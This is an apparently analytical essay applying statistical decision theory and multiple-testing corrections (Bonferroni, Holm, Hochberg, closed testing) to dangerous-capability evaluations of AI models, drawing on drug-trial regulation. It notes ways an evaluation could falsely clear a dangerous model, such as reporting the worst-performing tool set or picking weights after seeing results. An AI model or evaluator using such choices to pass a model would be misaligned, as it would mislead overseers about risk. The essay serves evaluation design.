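Montazerhodjat and Lo did this calculation for medicines. Their null hypothesis is that a drug does nothing for the disease and has side effects, so the significance level caps the chance of approving a useless drug. The other error is rejecting a drug that works. Trials for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally use a significance level of 2.5%, whatever the disease.

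They assign each error a harm per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They estimate the harm of a wrong approval at 0.07, using national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The harm of a wrong rejection is the severity of the disease under existing treatments, calculated as the sum of deaths and years lived with disability, divided by the sum of deaths and the number of people who have the disease. They multiply each harm by the number of patients affected. They also count harm from the trial itself, because subjects may take a useless drug and a longer trial delays a useful one for everybody.

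With a prior of 50% that the drug works, they then search for the sample size and cut-off that together give the lowest expected cost. For a given sample size, the best level is

α = Φ( ln(c2/c1)/s − s/2 ),

where c2 and c1 are the costs per patient of a wrong rejection and a wrong approval, s is the distance between a working and a useless drug in standard errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A more severe disease raises c2 and therefore α. They ran the calculation for 25 leading causes of death in the United States, six of which appear here.

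| Disease | Severity (c2) | Best α | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives error rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. If one accepts the costs it assumes, the standard 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

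The working paper also calculates what kind of disease would make a given trial design optimal. A trial with a 2.5% significance level and 90% power would be optimal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of about 0.02. At that severity, rejecting a good drug is about a third as bad as approving a useless one. None of the 25 diseases is that mild.

The best α depends heavily on the prior. Raising the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best α from 27.9% to 51.2%. Much of that increase occurs because a shorter trial becomes optimal. With the original number of patients, the formula would give about 33%.

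The method applies to capability evaluations better than its numbers do. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model corresponds to wrongly approving a drug, but is by far the more harmful of the two possible errors, so the significance levels should be well below those for even the mildest disease in the table. A more serious problem is that Montazerhodjat and Lo could estimate harms from records of millions of patients, and nobody has such records for AI-enabled catastrophes.

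The FDA has since proposed allowing criteria of this kind in its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a prior with the trial's data. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a sponsor may calibrate its success criterion to a conventional error rate, rely directly on a posterior probability, or base the criterion on benefits and risks or on decision theory. The FDA's own summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), asks sponsors to specify the prior in advance and justify it. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, sees the central message as being that sponsors must justify such designs, starting with explicit success criteria, and not just that the FDA now permits them.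 The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would not be binding.

### What current frameworks do instead

AI developers do take the difference in costs into account, but they express it in words rather than numbers. As a precaution, OpenAI has designated models as High, the level below Critical, without first establishing that they had the capability. Its use of "cannot rule out" for Astra was similarly cautious. Both practices make sense under the cost rule, since a developer that fears a catastrophe should act on a probability well below 50%. But a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI acted on a probability of 3% or 60%, and so cannot tell how cautious it was.

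Anthropic sets separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with novel ones. This is a sensible first step, because a novel weapon might defeat existing countermeasures and so do more harm. But greater harm alone does not mean the test for novel weapons needs a smaller α. If missing help with novel weapons would do ten times as much harm, but the prior odds of such help are a tenth as high, L × O0 is unchanged and so is the best cut-off.

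No company appears to state a tolerated error rate for these decisions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the cyber thresholds of eight developers, and none includes an error rate. Even the most numerical threshold, from Magic, a company that builds coding models, does not limit how often an evaluator may be wrong. Its criteria are whether the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold, and whether a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million would have a "substantial chance" of breaking such infrastructure.

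A risk tolerance would also help, although it is a different quantity. Stelling and colleagues want developers to express it as a probability and severity of harm, and a designer could convert this into an α. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that its decision on a model leads to a catastrophe, puts the prior probability that the model has the dangerous capability at 20%, and expects one in ten false clearances to lead to a catastrophe. Then 0.2 × α × 0.1 must be at most 0.001, so α can be at most 5%. If the developer accepts only a 1 in 10,000 chance, α can be at most 0.5%.

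The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring such a figure. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) expects signatories to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one allows the risk to be "conclusively ruled out", which no finite number of attempts can literally do. Under Commitment 4, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, signatories must specify criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must define measurable criteria in advance, but that each developer chooses the level of risk it finds acceptable. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for the limits of the assessment, but does not set the margin's size.

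A safety margin can partly replace a smaller α. Suppose a developer believes that danger starts at a 15% success rate and tests against 10% to be safe. With the usual cut-off of 4 successes in 100, it would clear a model at 15% only 0.04% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a model at 10%. If weak elicitation makes the 15% model perform at 10%, however, the margin no longer adds protection against chance.

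### If the costs and the prior are guesses

Nobody can measure the cost of an engineered pandemic or count how many past models of this kind turned out to be dangerous. A critic may fairly object that α = 0.03% only looks more scientific than 5%, and that a developer can reach any cut-off it likes by adjusting the inputs. The pancreatic cancer example shows that the inputs can matter a lot.

One reply is to calculate with ranges. Only the product L × O0 affects the cut-off, and for 100 attempts the evaluator can list every case. Three successes is the best cut-off for products from 5.7 to 31, two up to 168, one up to 917, and none up to about 5,000. (Apart from rounding, these limits are the sceptic's winnings in the betting example. The developer should clear the model once the sceptic holds more than L × O0 dollars, so the $20 rule amounts to a cost ratio of 1:80 at a 20% prior.)

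Suppose advisers' estimates of the cost ratio range from 1:200 to 1:2000, and their priors from 10% to 30%. The product of the cost ratio and the prior odds then ranges from 22 to 857. All the advisers would clear the model after 0 or 1 successes in 100 attempts, and none would after 4 or more, so they would disagree only about 2 or 3 successes. A harmless model produces one of those two results 46% of the time. With 300 attempts, they would disagree only about 12 or 13 successes, which a harmless model produces 1.6% of the time. In this setting, more data can largely make up for disagreement about the cost ratio and the prior.

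Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which could give the prior a firmer basis than a guess. A network breaks a risk into linked steps, attaches a probability to each, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. Some of these probabilities would still come from expert judgement, but other people could inspect and dispute them one at a time.

A designer can also do without a prior by using a minimax rule, which picks the cut-off with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, similarly evaluates medical decision rules by their maximum regret, the largest expected loss relative to the decision one would make knowing the truth. For C1 at 1:50, a cut-off of 2 successes has an expected loss of 0.10 if the model is dangerous and 0.32 if it is harmless. Its worst case of 0.32 is lower than the 0.39 for a cut-off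 of 3, so the minimax choice is 2, one stricter than with the 20% prior. At 1:1000 it is 1, the same as before.

Minimax removes the need to guess a prior, but the designer still has to estimate the cost ratio. It also ignores what is already known about the model, so a small model years behind the frontier would face the same cut-off as the most capable model in the world. Minimax seems most useful as a check on a developer whose prior looks conveniently low.

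The critic's alternative also relies on guesses, because every cut-off implies some. At a 20% prior, clearing C1 at 4 successes is optimal only if a false clearance is between 4 and 23 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would defend that range for the theft of a model that can automate AI research, yet the strict-sounding 5% level implies it. A developer could reply that its prior is only 5%, in which case the same cut-off would imply a ratio between 20 and 108. The developer therefore has to publish both the prior and the ratio, as in Kaur's reporting template, and fix them before the test.

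Some critics will judge a catastrophe so harmful that L × O0 exceeds 5,000. No result from 100 attempts could then justify clearing the model, and the developer would have to run a longer test or apply the measure without further testing.

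## Deciding which errors to count together

The cost rule gives an error rate for a decision, but two of the three decisions in the invented battery depend on two tests each, so the designer still has to work out how the tests' error rates combine. That depends on the rule that turns results into a decision, and under some rules errors don't accumulate at all. For this battery, it would be a mistake to divide the allowed error by five, the total number of tests, and test each at 1%.

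### When every evaluation must clear

The developer skips the misuse safeguards only if both A1 and A2 clear the model. Skipping them is wrong if the model has at least one of the two capabilities. Suppose it has the one that A1 measures. The developer can then go wrong only if A1 clears the model, whatever happens in A2, so

P(A1 and A2 both clear) ≤ P(A1 clears) ≤ α.

The same argument works with A2 if the model has the capability that A2 measures. It also works for any number of tests. If the model has at least one of the capabilities, clearing it on every test includes wrongly clearing it on the test for that capability, which happens with probability at most α. Each test can therefore run at the full α, whether or not the results are independent.

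Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union of claims (the model has A1's capability or A2's), and the evaluator rejects it only if every claim is rejected by its own test. The statistics paper *Familial inference* (2022) credits the method to a 1982 article by Roger Berger. Berger's 1980 report, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, contains the proof and applies the method to upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer accepts the fabric only if it passes a separate test for each standard. Berger's "consumer's risk", the chance of accepting bad fabric, corresponds to the chance of a false clearance, and his "producer's risk", the chance of having good fabric rejected, corresponds to the chance of a false alarm.

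The tests can use different significance levels. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves, for tests of whether two drug products are equivalent, that the joint error rate is at most the largest of the individual levels. Tightening A1 to 1% while A2 stays at 5% therefore leaves the guaranteed maximum error rate for the biology decision at 5%.

The guarantee is often pessimistic. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), on planning experiments with several outcomes, notes that the chance of rejecting two true null hypotheses is only α² if the tests are independent. In the battery, a model exactly at the threshold on both A1 and A2 would then get past both 0.06% of the time.

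A designer should not use up that slack by loosening both tests unless they can rule out a model that has only one of the capabilities. If A1 and A2 each cleared the model at 7 successes or fewer, a model with both capabilities would pass both tests 4.2% of the time, still under 5%. But a model with only A1's capability, and almost no successes on A2, would pass both 20.6% of the time. Berger shows that the worst case in general is a model where one property just fails its standard while all the others are very good. A designer who cannot exclude such a model has to keep each test at α.

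### The price in false alarms

If a developer waived all its measures only when all five evaluations cleared the model, false alarms would accumulate. With 94.9% power per test and independent results, a harmless model would avoid the measures 77% of the time. Dividing the 5% error limit by five as well would lower the cut-off from 4 successes to 3 and reduce that figure to 47%. The 5% guarantee does not require this correction, because the joint false-clearance rate is at most 2.4% without it.

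Technology companies have the same problem when they test changes to a product. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule that a change must not harm any of several "guardrail" measurements by more than a set margin. If ten independent guardrail tests each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten less than 11% of the time. The paper recommends leaving α unchanged and raising each test's power. With M tests, planning each one for a false-alarm rate of β/M keeps the false-alarm rate of the whole decision below β.

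For five evaluations and a total of 10%, each test may raise a false alarm at most 2% of the time. With 128 attempts and a cut-off of 6 successes, the false-alarm rate is 1.5% and the false-clearance rate is just under 2.4%. If the designer accepts a false-clearance rate close to the 5% limit, 103 attempts and a cut-off of 5 are enough. Either way, the extra attempts are a small burden compared with imposing measures on a quarter of harmless models.

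A cleverer way of combining the results probably could not avoid this drawback. Berger uses an earlier theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under fairly strict conditions, no rule with the same guarantee has a lower producer's risk, as long as better results never turn an acceptance into a rejection.

### When one clearance is enough

Some decisions reasonably follow the opposite rule. Suppose an attack requires two skills, A1 measures one and A2 the other, and people without the model's help could supply neither. The model then enables the attack only if it has both skills, so a clearance on either test is enough to skip the safeguards. The null hypothesis is that the model has both skills (an intersection), and the evaluator rejects it if at least one test rejects. This is a union-intersection test, and here the errors accumulate because each test is another chance to skip the safeguards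 wrongly. If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly skipping the safeguards is 9.8% with two independent tests and 22.6% with five.

The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides α by the number of tests. With two tests, each run at 2.5%, the cut-off stays at 4 successes because the real error rate at that cut-off is only 2.4%. With five tests, each run at 1%, the cut-off falls to 3. The table compares the two rules for five independent tests.

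| Rule for skipping the measure | Most successes allowed per test | Highest false-clearance rate | Chance that a harmless model avoids the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must clear | 4 | 2.4% | 77.0% |
| All five must clear | 3 | 0.8% | 46.8% |
| Any one suffices | 4 | 11.3% | over 99.9% |
| Any one suffices | 3 | 3.9% | over 99.9% |

Under the any-one rule, a harmless model has five chances to pass, and correcting for this loses almost no statistical power. The correction is unnecessary under the all-must-clear rule, where it would also greatly reduce power.

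Schultzberg and colleagues also cover mixtures of the two rules. Spotify releases a change only if at least one success measurement improves and every guardrail holds, so the success tests split α while each guardrail test uses all of α. Similarly, if a developer would skip a measure when C1 clears the model and at least one of A1 and A2 does too, running C1 at 5% and the other two at 2.5% each keeps the decision's false-clearance rate at or below 5%.

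A developer can end up using the any-one rule without writing it down. For example, it might run C1 with five different sets of tools and report the set on which the model did worst. If the model's true rate is 10% with every set, the chance of a false clearance is 11.3%, although the published result looks like a single test with a 2.4% error rate. The capability is present if any set of tools brings it out, so the developer should require a clearance with all five, which needs no correction to α.

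### Correcting the wrong error

Whether a decision rule calls for a correction to α can depend on the choice of null hypothesis. The rule "skip the measure only if every test clears" is equivalent to "apply the measure if any test flags". If the null hypothesis is that the capability is present, each rejection is a clearance, and α needs no correction because every test must reject before the measure is skipped. If the null hypothesis is that the capability is absent, each rejection is a flag and one is enough to trigger the measure, so false alarms accumulate across tests and a designer who follows the textbook will correct for them.

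Suppose each of five evaluations has the null hypothesis that the model is harmless, with a 2% success rate, and is meant to detect a model with a 10% success rate. At the 5% significance level, an evaluation flags a model that succeeds in at least 6 of 100 attempts, and it misses a model at 10% in 5.8% of cases. Dividing the significance level by five to correct for the five evaluations raises the threshold to 7 successes and the miss rate to 11.7%. It also lowers the chance that a harmless model triggers at least one of the five flags from 7.5% to 2.0%. The correction therefore protects the developer from unnecessary measures but doubles the chance of missing a dangerous model.

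This trade can be a bad one. For C1, with a 20% prior and a miss counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, moving the flagging point from 6 to 7 raises the expected loss from 0.59 to 1.17 false alarms. Always applying the measure without testing has an expected loss of only 0.80.

Misdirected corrections seem to be common in other fields. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, cites a review by Miguel García-Pérez of 109 psychology and methods articles that had corrected for multiple tests. In all of them, the researchers drew a separate conclusion from each test and never drew the joint conclusion that, according to Rubin, the correction is for. Rubin gives examples in which a result with a p-value between 0.025 and 0.05 was treated as non-significant only because of such a correction. In psychology this means a lost finding, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation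 it could mean a lost flag that leaves a dangerous model without safeguards.

Testing in both directions, with one cut-off for clearing a model and another for flagging it, needs no further correction. Koldanov and Koldanov (2025), in *Simultaneous testing of hypotheses and alternatives*, show that testing each hypothesis together with its opposite uses no more of the error allowance than testing one of them, because only one of the pair can be true. In C1, an evaluator can therefore use both of the earlier cut-offs, clearing the model at 4 successes or fewer and flagging it at 16 or more, each at the full 5% level.

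### Whether separate decisions belong together

The decision rule does not determine whether the battery's three decisions should share an error limit. Each decision concerns a separate measure: misuse safeguards, restricted access or weight security. The chance of a false clearance is below 5% for each decision, but the chance that the developer wrongly skips at least one of the three measures is higher.

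The size of the increase depends on what the model can do. If it has exactly one capability in each field, just at the threshold, and passes the other biology and cyber tests easily, the chance of a wrong decision is 6.9%. If it has all five capabilities, the chance is only 2.5%, because a wrong decision in biology or cyber would require the developer to wrongly clear the model on both of that field's tests. The earlier figure of 11.3% for the same model counted wrong tests, but counting wrong decisions is closer to what people outside the company care about.

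Rubin argues against any adjustment for separate claims. If the evaluator uses one test to reach one conclusion, there is one chance to be wrong about it, and running other tests alongside does not change that chance. Rubin writes that this holds even for millions of such conclusions from the same data. Only a claim that rests on "at least one" significant result needs a correction. On this view, the C1 decision is an individual claim, biology and cyber are all-must-clear claims, and each of the five tests runs at the level that the stakes of its own decision justify. Rubin does not object to a strict α, so a designer may choose 0.1% for C1 because the stakes are high, but the existence of another test such as A1 would not justify that choice.

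The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made a related argument in 1990. Nguyen, Hees and Hofner (2023) report in *Platform Trials* that Rothman and others hold that the choice of which tests to count together is arbitrary, and that nobody corrects across separate trials of separate drugs. The same could be said of AI evaluations. If one company tested a model's biology skills and another organisation tested its cyber skills, few people would ask either to use a stricter significance level because of the other's test.

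Rubin is right about individual error rates, but also says that a family-wise error rate supports only a conclusion about the family as a whole. Many statisticians would disagree. Control "in the strong sense", which Nguyen and colleagues describe as vital in confirmatory drug trials, limits the chance of any false rejection, no matter how many of the null hypotheses are true. A developer with such control could tell a regulator that there is at most a 5% chance that it wrongly skipped any measure. This is a useful claim about the individual decisions, and three separate tests at the 5% level would not support it.

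The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects on different grounds. As Rubin describes her view in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), the relevant error rate belongs to the procedure the researcher actually carried out, including unreported tests. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at 5% and reports the single significant one, the error rate is 64% by Mayo's accounting, while by Rubin's it is still 5% for the reported claim. Mayo's accounting is safer for capability evaluations. In the C1 example with five sets of tools, the developer's real rule was to clear the model if any set produced a clearance. Rubin's own categories would require a correction if the developer stated that rule openly, and the public faces the same risk whether or not the developer states it.

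### Where drug regulators draw the line

Drug regulators have had to decide such cases. A pivotal trial, on which approval depends, often tests a drug on several measures of benefit, and Pipper, Nordland and Holst (2025) write in *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* that this requires family-wise control. Without correction, a drug tested on five outcomes would have five chances to look effective by luck. The requirement changes when a trial must succeed on more than one outcome, and likewise when every evaluation must clear.

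Regulators' guidance is less helpful for platform trials, which test several treatments under a shared protocol and often compare them all with one control group. Nguyen and colleagues describe a confidential case in which three sponsors each planned to test a treatment in such a trial. The sponsors asked for the results to be treated as three independent trials, since they shared a protocol only for convenience. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asked for error control across all three because the shared control group meant the decisions would not be independent.

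Nguyen and colleagues simulated that trial with 150 patients in each group and three treatments that do nothing. Without a correction, the chance of at least one false positive was 12.5% with a shared control group and 14.0% with separate ones. But the chance of two or more was 2.1% with the shared group, against 0.7%. A run of bad luck among the control patients makes every treatment look good at once. The expected number of false positives was about 0.15 in both designs. So sharing a control group does not create more errors on average, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it cannot by itself decide whether to adjust. (Evaluations that share tools or graders can produce clusters of errors in the same way, a matter for the section on results that are not independent.)

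They put more weight on whether the hypotheses are connected. If a trial tests two doses of one drug, the sponsor has two chances to conclude wrongly that the drug works, so an adjustment is probably necessary. For unrelated drugs it probably isn't, though they want sponsors to justify the independence rather than assert it. They also ask whether declaring one treatment superior would affect the decision to continue another. Practicality matters too. One breast cancer platform has tested more than 20 treatments over more than ten years, with only about five running at a time, and correcting for all of them could be too strict to be workable. In its 2021 guidance on COVID-19 drugs, the FDA required no adjustment across treatments but acknowledged that this might produce several erroneous findings.

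By this standard, the battery's biology and AI research decisions are separate because they concern different capabilities and measures, and a clearance on C1 gives the developer no reason to remove safeguards against biological misuse. The cyber and AI research decisions might not be separate. If the developer would relax the security of its weights because the model had been cleared on B1 and B2, those tests would also feed the weight-security decision, and the designer would have to write out the full rule before setting any levels.

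### The public's total risk

The strongest reason to count the three decisions together is that the public bears the risk of all of them. Controlling the biology error separately does not help a person harmed by a cyberattack. Drug trials are a poor guide here because a patient usually takes only one of the treatments on the platform, whereas everyone is exposed to the risk from every measure that a developer wrongly skips. A few errors also matter less in some other fields. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of notes on statistics, gives the example of a brain scan with about 16,000 tests, where wrongly marking one or two spots as active does little harm, but a single wrongly skipped measure could be enough to cause a disaster.

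This argument is right about who bears the risk, but that alone does not justify a correction. If the harms simply add up, the expected total harm is the sum of the expected harms from the three decisions, whether or not their results are independent. The designer minimises that total by minimising each part, which the cost rule already does. Adding a cyber test to the battery does not make a wrong clearance on C1 any worse, so it is no reason to change the best cut-off for C1.

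There is a much stronger case for sharing an error limit across decisions when someone has capped the total risk. In the earlier example, a developer that accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from one decision could allow an α of 5%. If that cap covers the whole model, and each decision has the same prior and the same chance that a false clearance leads to catastrophe, the error rates for the three decisions can add up to at most 5%. Each test within a decision can still use that decision's full share, because all of its tests must clear. The table shows three ways to set the cut-offs with 100 attempts per test. The last column assumes that results are independent.

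| Approach | Most successes allowed: biology, cyber, AI research | Sum of the three highest false-clearance rates | Chance that a harmless model avoids all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, 5% each | 4, 4, 4 | 7.1% | 77.0% |
| Shared 5%, equal parts | 3, 3, 3 | 2.4% | 46.8% |
| Shared 5%, smallest part for AI research | 4, 4, 2 | 4.9% | 54.9% |

The unequal split uses more of the allowance and applies the strictest test to the decision where a false clearance would be most serious. It also leads to extra weight security on a harmless model 32% of the time, compared with 14% under the equal split. A developer that finds this rate too high can run more attempts on C1 alone.

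The sum can also be wrong if the harms interact. Wrongly relaxing weight security may do far more damage when the developer has also wrongly skipped the misuse safeguards, since a thief would also obtain a dangerous biological capability. The designer then has to estimate the harm from both errors occurring together, and cannot set each decision's cut-off separately.

A cap also requires a choice about which decisions it covers, and here Rothman's complaint about arbitrary families has some force. If the industry released ten models a year with three decisions each, and every decision concerned a capability exactly at the threshold, the expected number of wrongly skipped measures would be about 0.7 a year at the usual cut-off. One company's limit can't control that total. A government that wanted to cap it would have to give each developer a share and decide what happens when a developer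 releases more models than expected.

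## Choosing a correction procedure

When several results share one error limit, a correction procedure determines how small each p-value must be before the evaluator may clear the model on that evaluation. Different procedures can lead to different clearances from the same data. The table below compares three procedures using hypothetical results from all five evaluations in the invented battery. The last three columns give the largest p-value that each procedure accepts at each rank.

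| Evaluation | Successes in 100 | p-value | Bonferroni, 5% | Holm, 5% | Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A1 | 2 | 0.0019 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |
| A2 | 3 | 0.0078 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.06 |
| B1 | 4 | 0.0237 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| C1 | 5 | 0.0576 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The evaluator clears the model on three evaluations with Bonferroni's correction, on four with Holm's and on all five with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH). Without correction, the evaluator would clear it on four at the 5% level. The table treats the five evaluations as one family. The battery's all-must-clear rule doesn't require this, but the mechanics are easier to see with five results than with three decisions.

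### Bonferroni and Holm

Bonferroni's correction divides the error limit α by the number of tests m and rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most α/m. With five capabilities and a limit of 5%, the evaluator has at most a 1% chance of wrongly clearing the model on each capability it has. The chance of at least one such error can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most 5%. This holds whichever capabilities the model has and however the results depend on one another. It also holds when the results are whole-number counts of successes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains that a p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, its probability of falling below any given level is no greater than that level. In discrete tests, this probability may be smaller than the level.

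In Holm's procedure, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Three evaluations pass before B1, leaving two, so B1's limit is 0.05/2 = 0.025, and its p-value of 0.0237 just passes. C1 is last and fails, because its p-value is above 0.05. Bonferroni's limit for B1 stays at 0.01, so B1 is the one evaluation that Holm clears and Bonferroni does not.

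Relaxing the limit after each clearance doesn't weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model has m₀ of the capabilities. Just before the evaluator makes the first wrong clearance, all m₀ of the corresponding hypotheses have yet to be rejected, so the limit is at most α/m₀. A first error therefore requires at least one of those m₀ p-values to fall below α/m₀, which by Bonferroni's argument happens with probability at most α.

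Holm's procedure clears everything that Bonferroni's does, under the same assumptions. An evaluator who only wants to limit the chance of any false clearance has no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni.

### Closed testing

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing, which *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) traces to a 1976 paper by Marcus and colleagues. In closed testing, the evaluator takes every combination of capabilities the model might have and tests, at the full level α, the claim that the model has all the capabilities in that combination. Five capabilities make 31 combinations, from each one alone to all five together. The evaluator may clear the model on B1 only after rejecting the claim for every combination that includes B1's capability.

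One of the 31 combinations is the set of capabilities the model has, and the evaluator can make a false clearance only by rejecting that combination. This happens with probability at most α, so the chance of any false clearance is also at most α.

Holm's procedure results from testing each combination with Bonferroni's correction, which rejects a combination of k capabilities if its smallest p-value is at most α/k. For B1, the hardest combination to reject is B1 with C1, whose smaller p-value of 0.0237 is just under the limit of 0.025. Combinations that include A1, A2 or B2 are easily rejected because those p-values are very small. B1 is also rejected on its own at the 5% level, so the evaluator clears the model on B1. The evaluator does not clear it on C1, which is not rejected even when tested alone.

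Bonferroni's correction is wasteful because it keeps using the limit for all five capabilities even after the data have ruled out that the model has all five. Hartog and Lei add that any procedure controlling the family-wise error rate either is a closed test or can be improved on by another procedure. The evaluator can sort the p-values instead of working through all 31 combinations of capabilities.

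### Simes, Hommel and Hochberg

A designer can use a different test inside the closed procedure, such as the Simes test. This test sorts the k p-values in a combination and rejects the combination if the smallest is at most α/k, or the second smallest is at most 2α/k, and so on up to the largest at α. It can therefore reject when several p-values are moderately small, even if none is small enough for Bonferroni's test to reject. *Optimizing Graphical Procedures for Multiplicity Control in a Confirmatory Clinical Trial* (2019) notes that closed testing with the Simes test gives Hommel's procedure.

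Hochberg's procedure is a simpler and slightly weaker version. It uses Holm's limits but starts with the largest p-value. If that is at most α, the evaluator clears the model on every evaluation. Otherwise the evaluator compares the second largest with α/2, the third with α/3 and so on, stops at the first p-value within its limit, and clears the model on that evaluation and all those with smaller p-values. For the five results here, C1's p-value is above 0.05 but B1's is within 0.025, so the evaluator clears the model on the same four evaluations as under Holm's procedure.

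The two procedures can give opposite results. If the model had succeeded exactly 4 times in every evaluation, all five p-values would be 0.0237. The evaluator would then clear nothing under Holm, because the first p-value is above 0.01, but would clear everything under Hochberg, because the largest is below 0.05.

The extra power comes with an extra assumption. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Optimal multiple testing under family-wise error control*, state that Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence, while Hochberg and Hommel need independent results or a form of positive dependence. If the dependence takes the worst possible form, the error rate of Hochberg's procedure with two tests can reach 7.5% when the designer intended 5%. Holm is the safer default unless the designer can defend the assumption. (Resampling corrections, which estimate the dependence from the data, belong with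 the treatment of dependent results.)

All these procedures lose power as the family grows. In Dubey and Huo's simulations, the average power of Hommel's method falls from 55.5% with three hypotheses to 33.4% with twelve. The power of their own algorithm, which calculates the most powerful rule for a specified model of the data, falls only from 63.8% to 61.0%. The algorithm needs independent p-values and a known distribution of p-values for false null hypotheses. To specify that distribution for a capability battery, evaluators must know in advance how often harmless models succeed, and few know this well enough to rely on it for a clearance.

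### From five evaluations to three decisions

The developer skips a measure only if both tests for that decision clear the model, so the larger of A1's and A2's p-values can serve as the p-value for the biology decision, and the larger of B1's and B2's as the p-value for the cyber decision.

The p-values are then 0.0078 for the biology decision, 0.0237 for cyber and 0.0576 for AI research. Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so only biology passes. Under Holm, biology passes at 0.0167, cyber passes at 0.025 because only two decisions remain, and AI research fails at 0.05. The developer would skip the misuse safeguards under either procedure but leave cyber access unrestricted only under Holm.

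Correcting over five evaluations would have led to the same measures, but only because successes come in whole numbers. With 100 attempts, no possible p-value lies between 0.0078 and 0.0237, so the limits of 0.01 (for five evaluations) and 0.0167 (for three decisions) both give a cut-off of 3 successes. In evaluations with more attempts, the gaps between possible p-values are smaller, and correcting over three decisions instead of five evaluations clears harmless models more often.

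If results are independent, a developer with a harmless model avoids all three measures 46.8% of the time under Bonferroni, 76.8% under Holm, and 77.0% with no correction across decisions. Holm's family-wise guarantee therefore lowers the chance of avoiding all three by only 0.2 percentage points in this case.

That guarantee can be too weak to meet a cap on total risk. In the earlier example, a developer accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, gave each capability a 20% prior and expected one false clearance in ten to end in catastrophe. Bonferroni, with the 5% limit split equally among the three tests, meets the cap exactly, since 3 × 0.2 × 0.0167 × 0.1 is 0.001. Under Holm, a model with a dangerous AI research capability is often tested for it at the full 5% limit, because the model is usually harmless in biology and cyber and passes those tests first. If the three capabilities occur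 independently, the model has at least one of them 48.8% of the time. Holm then guarantees only that the chance of wrongly skipping a measure is at most 2.4%, and the chance of catastrophe at most about 2.4 in 1,000.

Bonferroni also limits the expected number of false clearances, and capping expected harm requires that limit for each decision separately. A developer that promises "at most a 5% chance of any wrongly skipped measure" should use Holm. A developer that has divided a risk budget among its decisions should keep each decision within its share.

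### Unequal shares

Weighted Bonferroni allows unequal shares of α. Each hypothesis gets its own limit, fixed in advance, and the guarantee holds as long as the limits add up to at most α. The weights should reflect how much harm a wrong decision would cause. Suppose a developer considers biological misuse the worst outcome and allots 0.005 to biology, 0.015 to cyber and 0.030 to AI research. None of the three null hypotheses is rejected, because the p-values of 0.0078, 0.0237 and 0.0576 all exceed their limits.

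Biology would have passed with an equal share. Most of the allowance taken from it went to AI research, where it made no difference because C1's result fails even at the full 5%. Holm's idea cannot help with this split either, because the evaluator can pass on allowance only after a first clearance.

A developer more worried about AI research might reorder the same three numbers, using 0.005 for AI research, 0.015 for biology and 0.030 for cyber. Biology and cyber would then both pass. The same results can therefore support two clearances or none, depending on which harm the developer ranks worst. An evaluator who chose the weights after seeing the results could choose which evaluations pass.

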